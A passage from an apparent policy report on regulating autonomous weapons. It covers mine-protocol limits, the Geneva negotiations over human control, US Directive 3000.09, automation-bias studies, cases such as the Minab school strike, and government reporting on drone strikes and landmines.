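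This answer works for civilians in some places, but not for people who are wounded or surrendering, who are most numerous where the fighting is. A soldier who drops a rifle still matches a profile of soldiers, whereas a crew that climbs out of its tank no longer matches a profile of tanks. Opponents of the ban would need to show that software can reliably recognise surrender and incapacity in smoke, darkness and mud, because a limit on area or time cannot replace that ability.

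Some states already have special rules for autonomous weapons that target people, without accepting a ban on them. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships from its senior-level review, but only if their targets are equipment. This is weaker than a prohibition, and the US government can change it alone. A ban would be simpler, like the rule against gas, because a side whose soldiers were attacked by person-seeking weapons would not have to argue about whether the attack broke limits on area or time. Its weakness is that the armies now most interested in such weapons are fighting a war.

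A rule on use in armed conflict is not enough to address the argument about policing, because it would not bind police officers at home. The ICRC's paragraph addresses that argument by covering development as well as use, so governments that would accept a battlefield limit may still refuse the paragraph.

### Mines and the limits of Amended Protocol II

A landmine also attacks when triggered, after its user has gone. An anti-personnel mine does well on area and number of attacks, because it stays in one place and can strike only once. It does badly on time and targets, because it can remain dangerous for decades and anyone's footstep can set it off. Much of the harm comes after the soldiers have left and people return to farm.

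In 1996, governments tried to limit the harm mines cause by revising the Conventional Weapons Convention's protocol on them. Amended Protocol II lets armies possess most mines but controls how they lay them. Armies must record where the mines are and, unless circumstances do not permit it, give civilians effective advance warning of mines that may affect them. After active hostilities end, they must clear the mines in territory they control and share their records with the other side and the United Nations.

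Under the protocol, an army must limit either where it lays anti-personnel mines or how long they stay active. It may lay long-lived mines by hand, but only inside an area that it marks, monitors with soldiers, and fences or otherwise closes to civilians. It must clear them before it leaves, unless enemy action forces it out. Outside such an area, it must use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always have both features, since nobody can fence them off in time.

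The protocol requires at least 90% of the mines to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain on the ground after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. The backup makes the others far less dangerous, but deminers cannot tell which ones still work and have to treat them all as live.

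China, Pakistan and Russia, among the states that mattered most, were slow to accept the time limit. They used an option in the protocol to postpone the self-destruct requirements for up to nine years.

Failure rates in war can also be much higher than a weapon's owners expect. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, before the protocol's figures existed. The US military gave a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen mines. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that clearance contractors had found well over 1,000. That is still within the 10% that the protocol allows to fail, so the protocol's limit was probably more realistic than the military's estimate. There is similar reason to doubt an autonomous weapon's shut-off timer until someone has tested it outside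 the laboratory.

The fencing rule had its largest test in India and Pakistan, which had both joined the amended protocol. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two armies massed along their border and laid mines along much of its length, including on farmland, in one of the largest minelaying operations since the late 1990s. Both governments said they had recorded, marked and fenced the minefields as the protocol required. But campaigners who track mine use collected reports of civilians killed and injured in both countries during 2002, and questioned whether the precautions had worked. Clearing the mines took years, although war never broke out.

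It is unclear how far either army broke the protocol, because the assurances came from the governments themselves and no outside inspectors checked the fences. An army could also meet the requirement on the day it laid the mines and still fail to protect people, because fences fall down, villagers take the wire and farmers need their fields. Conditions also favoured compliance, since both were regular armies on their own territory, were not fighting and had time to put up signs. Russian troops left unmarked mines and booby traps behind when they withdrew from parts of Ukraine in 2022, although Russia was a party to the protocol by then. The protocol's exception for armies driven out by the enemy weakens the duty to clear mines just when civilians are about to return.

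Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls the amended protocol a clear humanitarian improvement, but says it came too late and that consensus kept it weak, which led many governments to the 1997 ban. The mine rules were also weak because they relied partly on fences, which protect people only while soldiers maintain them. A properly built self-destruct fuse needs no further effort from anyone, so limits inside a weapon are more likely to keep working after a retreat than limits that depend on its owner's continued care.

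### Applying the mine rules to autonomous weapons

A loitering munition can operate only until it runs out of fuel or battery power, but a self-launching sea mine may stay armed for months, and a gun guarding a border could operate for years. Pilots in Ukraine already land small drones beside roads and leave them until a vehicle comes past. If software watched for vehicles instead, such a drone would work much like a mine that can fly to its target. Its power supply would no longer limit the length of the attack, because a drone on the ground uses little power.

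For weapons like these, drafters can borrow the protocol's combination of a main mechanism and an independent backup. The December draft included a version of this idea, under which states should be able to deactivate the weapons in a timely manner or equip them to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, but it gave no figures. A stronger rule would set a maximum failure rate for the shut-off at the end of the permitted time and require a backup that does not depend on the same software, such as a battery with a fixed life.

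A single figure for area or search time would not work so well. A two-hour search over open ocean may endanger nobody, while ten minutes over a city may be too long, and a limit strict enough for the city would make the weapon useless at sea. Governments also disagree far more about these numbers than about a fuse's failure rate.

The rule can instead require the person who orders each attack to set four limits before launch: the types of target, the boundary of the search area, the time at which the weapon must stop and the maximum number of strikes. The weapon would have to stop when it reached any of these limits, and only a person could extend them. For the munition on the coast, the order might allow one model of radar, 25 square kilometres, 20 minutes and two strikes. This is stricter than wording under which a user "can" limit the weapon, because launching without setting the limits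 would itself break the rule.

A careless commander could still order a search of 10,000 square kilometres for a week. Drafters can reduce this risk by setting limits for particular settings, such as a much smaller area and shorter time over land than over open sea, and by banning searches over towns. Armed forces would probably accept such limits at sea first, because their current practice there is already well within them.

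## Requiring human judgement over an attack

Almost every government agrees that people must exercise judgement over an attack. They can agree easily because the words can describe very different practices. One commander may study a coast for an hour before launching a munition that nobody can recall. Another officer may approve a hundred targets proposed by software, spending a few seconds on each. Their governments could both describe this as human control.

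### Four parts that someone can check

A drafter can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking who decides, what that person must know, when they decide, and whether they can stop the weapon.

| Part | Vague wording | Wording that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "A human" | A named officer in the chain of command, with the authority to refuse |
| What they know | "Understands the system" | The officer has seen the test results for this software version and recent imagery of the area |
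| When they decide | "Retains control" | Before launch, and again after a stated time or number of strikes |
| Whether they can stop it | "Can intervene" | A working abort link or, without one, a short timer |

A draft discussed in the last week of the Geneva talks barred an autonomous weapon from substantially changing its own mission unless a human authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that this human could be someone working for the manufacturer, and asked for the words "a human operating the system" (United Nations, 2026).

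The officer needs to understand both the weapon and the place where it will be used. The officer needs to know which civilian objects the software confuses with its targets and in what conditions testers tried it, but not how a neural network works. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots (2026) treat this functional understanding as a key component of human control. The ICRC (2026) noted in August that the draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which would help an officer gain that understanding. Understanding the weapon is no use, however, if the officer's information about the area is years old.

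The last two parts depend on each other, because an officer who cannot call off a strike has to get everything right before launch. During the talks the United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". The qualification is fair to weapons that already exist, but in future purchases a state could make intervention infeasible by choosing munitions without a communications link. A rule could deal with this by allowing such munitions a much shorter search than those an operator can recall.

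### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The British advocacy group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who only presses a button, and many governments adopted the phrase as their opening position. The United States and others resisted it because the law of war contains no such standard. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which made the amount of control depend on the circumstances. Reaching Critical Will reported that a few participants in January 2026 wanted the draft to require that people always retain that judgement and control.

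By the final week the wording was "human judgement and control", with a clarification that this didn't mean constant direct control. Human Rights Watch listed that paragraph among the key elements to keep. The Chair then proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement", and delegations spent much of an afternoon discussing the difference.

Israel supported the change because it thought the old word order suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, but that judgement must stay human. Pakistan warned that if the text attaches "human" only to "judgement", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Norway,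 China and Sri Lanka also preferred the old order. Belgium pointed out that even the old phrase had been a compromise for delegations that wanted "meaningful human control".

The more important argument was about what people must be able to do after launch. One version of the paragraph allowed direct or indirect control if people determined that the expected effects would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this version by making that determination in good faith, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care sometimes requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Ireland had already proposed that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Pakistan preferred this proposal, and Norway was willing to build on it.

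Singapore objected that Ireland's proposal was impossible to apply in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to abort an attack after a person no longer can. Norway thought Ireland's wording required people to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law calls for one, but did not require constant control. That reading is sensible, but it would make a radar-hunting munition with no communications link hard to use, because its user cannot act on new information.

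The ICRC's position lies between the two camps. It accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but argued that people must control the weapon's effects in each particular attack. This is the most useful formulation for someone drafting rules, because it lets a force use an automatic gun at sea but rules out a weapon whose effects nobody can limit.

The adopted text kept the reversed order. A week later, the Chair told a preparatory meeting that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures, according to the United Nations transcript. Governments disagree about how much this adds. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of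 war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It also reads the text as permitting a weapon to perform functions by itself, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has already authorised.

Under Turkey's interpretation, a state that launches a weapon without any real human assessment acts unlawfully only if it also breaks an older rule, such as distinction. Australia and Israel had likewise told the meeting that human control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate duty. Russia's view that each state should choose its own methods of human control would give states even more freedom. A government could then describe activating a hundred drones for a week as its chosen method, and other states would have no agreed standard by which to object.

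The United States took a firmer line on one point than its reputation in these talks might suggest. It said that "can" was too weak in a measure under which users "can limit" a weapon's effects, because the law obliges people to limit them as necessary. It considered three measures necessary in every attack: use within a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. An agreement on only those three might be more useful than another year of argument about word order.

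### The American test of "appropriate" judgement

The United States has had its own rule since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. They have also said that human judgement can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

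The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires testing in realistic conditions, training, and designs that keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or request further input from its operator. These requirements are stronger safeguards than the directive's phrase about human judgement, because testers can check whether a weapon stops when it should.

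Some weapons also need a senior-level review. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the weapon: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Before troops receive it, the first two must approve it again, together with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

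The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from the review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire only at equipment, if they defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks or protect uncrewed vehicles. Non-lethal measures such as jamming are also exempt when their targets are equipment. A ship's automatic gun therefore does not need the review, but a drone that hunts for vehicles on its own would.

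It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon met the criteria or the department had waived the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days, along with the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

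On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (DefenseScoop 2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The directive's legal form is a weakness, because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress, as an expert told Small Wars Journal (2026).

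A Senate bill would write part of the test into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Armed Services Committee adopted the "appropriate levels" phrase in June, along with a list of what systems must have. The list includes supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. These requirements are much closer to something an inspector could check. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and in late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still asking Congress to include such guardrails in the final defence bill.

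### When a person approves but does not decide

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to refuse but no good grounds for doing so. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown that the computer was wrong.

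On 2 April another Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer displayed the jet as a ballistic missile and the officer in charge told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness. The system was in automatic mode, so this order led it to fire, although the officer had not intended to order a launch.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software, and that their largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq in 2003, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and almost everything in the sky was friendly.

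People can also misread correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an airliner that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. The navy's investigation blamed the errors largely on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. An automatic system relying on Aegis data alone might have made a better choice. The crew's error was nearly the opposite of blind trust in computers, although some writers cite the case as an example of it.

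The reports from Gaza concern a different problem, the volume of targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot test either version, but even if the allegation is entirely true, it does not involve an autonomous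 weapon, because a person approved each attack.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. A preliminary Pentagon report found that the United States had struck the school unintentionally, according to Newswav, citing the *New York Times*. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

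American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. In testimony for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a related data platform with helping forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it could process before Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and may have prepared some targets long before.

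The Pentagon has not published its review, so the fullest account of it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to a summary on the Chinese news outlet ifeng, the school site had once been a military facility, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

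Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Commanders may have bypassed warnings about old intelligence, according to reporting cited by Just Security. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than these findings, in which reliance on AI was one factor alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Nobody has published evidence that the software misidentified the building. According to the available accounts, it passed on a record that was already wrong, and people assumed it would have warned them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but with the inquiry unpublished, the software's exact part remains unresolved.

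Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The strike on the school in Minab may well have satisfied that promise, even though the school had been visible in satellite images for at least seven years. A better rule would have required the approving officer to look at a recent image of the site, or named the person responsible for checking the age of the intelligence.

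### Experiments on trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-trust in automated advice. It leads people either to act on a wrong instruction or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data appear to have made the second mistake.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor the instruments of a simplified flight simulator, which the students knew were reliable. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those working without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

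*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that simulated targeting decisions, one with students and one with online volunteers. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures labelled as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its label, and participants had to say which it was, hear a robot's opinion, and choose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their answer, and accuracy fell from around 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. This happened even though the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilian victims and urged them to take the task seriously. But participants were guessing from memory and had no second source to consult, so an officer with a live video feed might resist bad advice better.

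There is less evidence from soldiers. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who chose whether to attack when civilians might also be hit. Each cadet worked without software, with software that favoured attacking, and with software that favoured restraint. The software's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either version than without software. The difficult cases had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how many of the software's errors the cadets would have caught. But it suggests that whoever decides how cautious the software is also influences the officers who are supposed to check it.

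Training may reduce automation bias, up to a point. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore lead operators to rely on AI too much. None of these studies measured trained crews over months of real operations, where boredom could increase the bias and painful mistakes could reduce it.

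### Thirty seconds per proposal

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For example, if one supervisor watches 20 munitions and each proposes six attacks an hour, the supervisor receives 120 proposals an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If radio calls, status checks and short breaks take up 20 minutes of each hour, the supervisor has only 20 seconds to review each one.

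| Munitions per supervisor | Proposals an hour | Seconds for each | Seconds for each, after 20 minutes of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 12 | 300 | 200 |

Proposals will also arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and average two a minute, about one minute in seven will bring four or more. A convoy crossing the area could trigger half the munitions at once.

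Suppose that a proper check takes two minutes, enough to look at the object, search its surroundings for civilians and consult a map of protected sites. Checking the 120 proposals made each hour would then take four hours of work, which requires six supervisors if each has 40 usable minutes per hour. An army short of people will be tempted to keep one supervisor and shorten the check, and a rule that requires only "human judgement" would not forbid this.

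A minimum time is the simplest remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds, which commanders could waive, before an autonomous lethal engagement. The supervisor described above already has 30 seconds. Five seconds would prevent a reflexive click, and perhaps an accidental launch like the one that killed the F/A-18 pilot, but nobody can assess a street in that time. A much longer minimum would suit planned strikes on buildings but would work badly against a vehicle, which may drive into a crowd during the delay. People can also wait out a delay without looking at the screen.

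A cap on proposals per person limits the workload directly, and a force can build it into the software. The cap has to count targets rather than approvals, or a unit could bundle 15 vehicles into one proposal. Armed forces should set the number by testing supervisors. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Armed forces could similarly plant false proposals in exercises and raise the workload until supervisors begin to miss them. If supervisors catch nearly all of the planted errors at 15 proposals an hour but only two thirds at 60, the cap should be near 15. A cap also gives commanders a reason to seek better software, because poor proposals count towards the limit.

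A commander who approves the area and target type before launch does not have to rush, and can spend an hour on a decision that covers every later strike. This is the right approach for radars, warships and other objects that are military by nature, within tight limits on area and duration. It fails when the decision depends on details that appear only at the last moment, such as whether a lorry carries ammunition or civilians. Sri Lanka warned in Geneva that "indirect" control could come to mean only programming the weapon before the mission, and the warning is justified for targets of this kind.

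A rule should therefore set the method by the kind of target. For objects that are military by nature, it could accept approval before launch, with a fresh decision if the commander learns that conditions have changed and a link or timer allows the weapon to stop. For objects whose status depends on their use, and for people if a state insists on targeting them, it should require approval of each attack, a tested limit on the supervisor's workload, and a recent image or other evidence that did not come from the software proposing the attack. The independent evidence matters most, because a supervisor who sees only what the software has selected can do little except agree with it, however much time the rule allows.

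### Defences too fast for individual approval

A rule that a person must approve each attack cannot work for a gun like Phalanx. Crews would ignore it, as submarine captains ignored the duty to rescue the crews of ships they sank. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation excludes time-critical defensive systems from its minimum requirement for human judgement.

The exclusion does not have to remove human judgement from air defence, because somebody still decides when to switch on automatic mode. A rule can require a named officer to make that decision in response to a specific threat, after checking for civilian and friendly aircraft nearby. The officer would also have to set the sector in which the gun may fire. The permission should lapse after a few hours unless the officer renews it. In Iraq in 2003, a requirement to justify automatic mode again each day would have forced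 someone to notice how few missiles were coming and how many allied aircraft were passing overhead.

The exemption also needs firm limits, or attackers will claim it for other weapons, such as a drone whose pilot is about to lose the video link. The American exemption is a reasonable model because it covers only the local defence of bases, ships and vehicles, requires an operator to supervise, and allows only equipment as targets. Patriot fits this model less well than Phalanx because its missiles reach much farther and its computer can mistake a crewed jet for a missile. For longer-range systems, the rule could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which are few and have a distinctive path, but require an operator's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This would not have saved the F/A-18, which the computer took for a ballistic missile, so crews would also need a second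 sensor or a link to other radars before using automatic mode where friendly aircraft are flying.

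## Reporting on use to the public and to other states

Outsiders rarely see what limits an officer set before launch, so other governments, courts and the families of the dead learn how a force used a weapon only if the force tells them or somebody works it out from the wreckage. A transparency rule requires the force to tell them. Governments accept such rules more readily than inspections, partly because they write the reports themselves.

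### What a force can disclose

| What the force publishes | Who can check it | What it will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Its policy on use | Anyone can read it, but few can see whether units follow it | Rules of engagement and target profiles |
| Numbers of weapons and strikes | Rival intelligence services for ships and launchers, almost nobody for software | Stocks, locations and the share of attacks that software chose |
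| Civilian deaths and injuries | Families, hospitals, journalists and campaigners | Video, and the intelligence that identified the dead |
| Incidents, such as a hit on the wrong object | Survivors, and allies who were nearby | The technical cause |

Some of this secrecy is justified. If an enemy learned that a radar-hunting munition searches for 20 minutes, its crews would switch off their radars for 25. Delaying reports helps with details that go out of date, such as the area a munition searched, but a target profile remains useful to the enemy for as long as the software is in service.

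Readers can learn very little about a weapon from a count of mistaken strikes unless the army also publishes how many munitions it launched. Six strikes on the wrong object in a year would be alarming if the army had launched 60 munitions and much less so if it had launched 6,000.

### "Near certainty" and American drone strikes

From 2002 the United States used armed drones to kill suspected terrorists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, outside its acknowledged wars. Pilots controlled these drones, so they were not autonomous weapons, but the strikes are the fullest test so far of how a state reports on its use of a weapon it already owns and means to keep.

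In May 2013 President Obama approved guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". Officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. The requirement on civilian harm was stricter than the proportionality rule, which allows some. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Obama described the standard in a speech, but the government released the guidance only in August 2016, with parts blacked out, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

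Civilian deaths fell, but much of the fall came before the guidance. In Pakistan the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 128 strikes and at least 89 civilian deaths in 2010, 50 strikes and at least 13 deaths in 2012, and 27 strikes with no confirmed civilian deaths in 2013. The guidance probably formalised a practice that was already tightening. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the White House had exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat.

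Near certainty also depended on what observers could see. In December 2013 a strike in Yemen hit a wedding procession and killed 12 men, and Human Rights Watch concluded that some or all of them may have been civilians. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Long surveillance had not detected them.

### The official count

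On 1 July 2016 Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish figures by 1 May each year on strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The order allowed the director to protect intelligence sources and methods. It also required the director to explain the general methodology and, where "feasible and appropriate", the general reasons why official figures differed from credible outside ones.

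The director's office (ODNI) published its first count the same day. Its *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Independent groups had estimated from just over 200 to slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths for the same period, so even their lowest estimate was about 1.7 times the highest official one. The government acknowledged these estimates alongside its own (MPR News, 2016).

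Each side had evidence that the other lacked. The government had intercepts and video, while journalists and campaigners had talked to families and local officials. The two sides could also classify the same dead man differently, although ODNI denied that it treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant. The summary did not break the total down by country, date or strike, so nobody could see how officials had counted a disputed attack, and a Yemeni family could not learn whether its dead were among the 116.

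ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), released in January as Obama was leaving office, lists 53 strikes. Just Security reported that the government counted 431 to 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death in them. At the earlier rate, 53 strikes would have killed between seven and 13 non-combatants. Crews may have become more careful, or their targets may have been easier. For example, a single strike on a training camp in Somalia in March 2016 killed about 150 people, a third of the year's total. Officials may also have missed some deaths. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations using only an annual total.

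The figures also excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where American aircraft were dropping far more bombs. The president decided which places counted as areas of active hostilities, so he could narrow the rule's coverage by designating another place as one. President Trump did this for parts of Yemen and Somalia in March 2017.

*Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, published by CNA, an American research organisation unconnected to CNAS, presents the case as a success. In its account, the United States adopted strict standards and became more open, civilian casualties appeared to fall, criticism eased, and interest in international restrictions on armed drones declined. That sequence is plausible, but the first official figures appeared three years after the guidance, when most of the fall in civilian casualties in Pakistan had already happened. If openness did reduce the pressure for a treaty,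 it also left fewer people ready to object when a later president ended that openness.

### American reporting after 2017

Trump replaced Obama's guidance in October 2017 with looser principles, which kept near certainty that no civilians would be harmed as the normal standard but allowed exceptions. His administration missed the 1 May 2018 deadline for the next annual count. On 6 March 2019 Trump revoked the section of the 2016 order that required the count. Officials called the requirement superfluous because Congress had by then ordered the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year.

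That was true of the armed forces but not of the CIA, which the law on Pentagon reports did not cover. The only regular public count that included the CIA's strikes, which were the most secretive, had therefore ended, and the Biden administration did not bring it back.

The Pentagon continued to publish reports, listing about 499 civilian deaths for 2017, 120 for 2018, 132 for 2019 and 23 for 2020. Much of the drop after 2017 was due to the end of the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. Airwars, a British group that tracks reports of civilian harm, counted at least 102 deaths for 2020, more than four times the official number.

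Outside investigators did more than the annual report to change what officials admitted. In March 2019 Amnesty International published evidence that five American strikes in Somalia had killed 14 civilians. US Africa Command acknowledged no civilian deaths there at the time. Within weeks it admitted that a 2018 strike had killed a woman and a child, and from April 2020 it published quarterly reports on allegations of civilian harm. In 2021 the *New York Times* showed that a drone strike in Kabul had killed an aid worker and his relatives, and later published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential casualty assessments. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with new staff to carry it out, and that October Biden restored stricter rules for strikes.

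The second Trump administration reversed much of this. In early 2025 it relaxed the limits on strikes and moved to close the Pentagon offices that worked on civilian harm. Since September 2025 officials have announced attacks on boats that they accuse of smuggling drugs. They often post a death toll and a video on social media, but they do not name the dead or give the evidence against them. These announcements are quicker and more frequent than Obama's annual figures, but no one can use them to check whether the targets were lawful. The Pentagon also has not published its review of the Minab school strike.

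The near-certainty standard probably saved lives, at least by making a careful practice harder to loosen. The annual count exposed a disagreement about numbers, but there is little sign that it changed how anyone conducted strikes. The reporting requirement that Congress wrote into law lasted longer than the one a president ordered.

### Reports under the mine treaties

More than 100 states have accepted Amended Protocol II, the Convention's rules on mines, and each is supposed to report every year. The reports cover training, clearance programmes, national laws, technical cooperation and steps to meet the protocol's technical requirements, such as self-destruct fuses. Many parties skip years, and a party with nothing new can tick a box saying so. Parties do not have to tell each other how many mines they laid that year or where, so the reports contain little information about the conduct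 that the protocol limits.

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives each state 180 days after joining to declare its stockpile, its mined areas, and any mines it keeps for training. The state must then update the declaration by 30 April each year.

Almost every party to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has filed its first report. Tuvalu's, due in August 2012, was the only one overdue in late 2025, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its sister coalition on cluster munitions. By the campaigners' tallies, roughly three quarters of parties filed annual updates in the best years of the mid-2000s, but about half or fewer have done so in most years since 2010. The treaty's compliance committee wrote to all 164 parties in March 2025 to remind them why reports matter, according to the convention's published observations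 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

The reporting rate makes compliance look somewhat worse than it is. Of the 166 parties in 2025, 114 still had obligations to fulfil (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025), and many of the other 52 would have had little to report. The more serious gaps are among states that hold mines. Venezuela's latest figure for the mines it keeps for training dates from 2011, Kenya's from 2007 and Djibouti's from 2004.

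A reporting system needs someone to maintain its archive. From September 2025, a fault in the UN's database kept many reports out of public view, so nobody could calculate a reliable rate for the most recent year in the yearbook. Mine Action Review's *Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* lists Ukraine among the mine-affected states that had filed no report for 2024 by 1 November 2025, although the Monitor quotes from Ukraine's report for that year.

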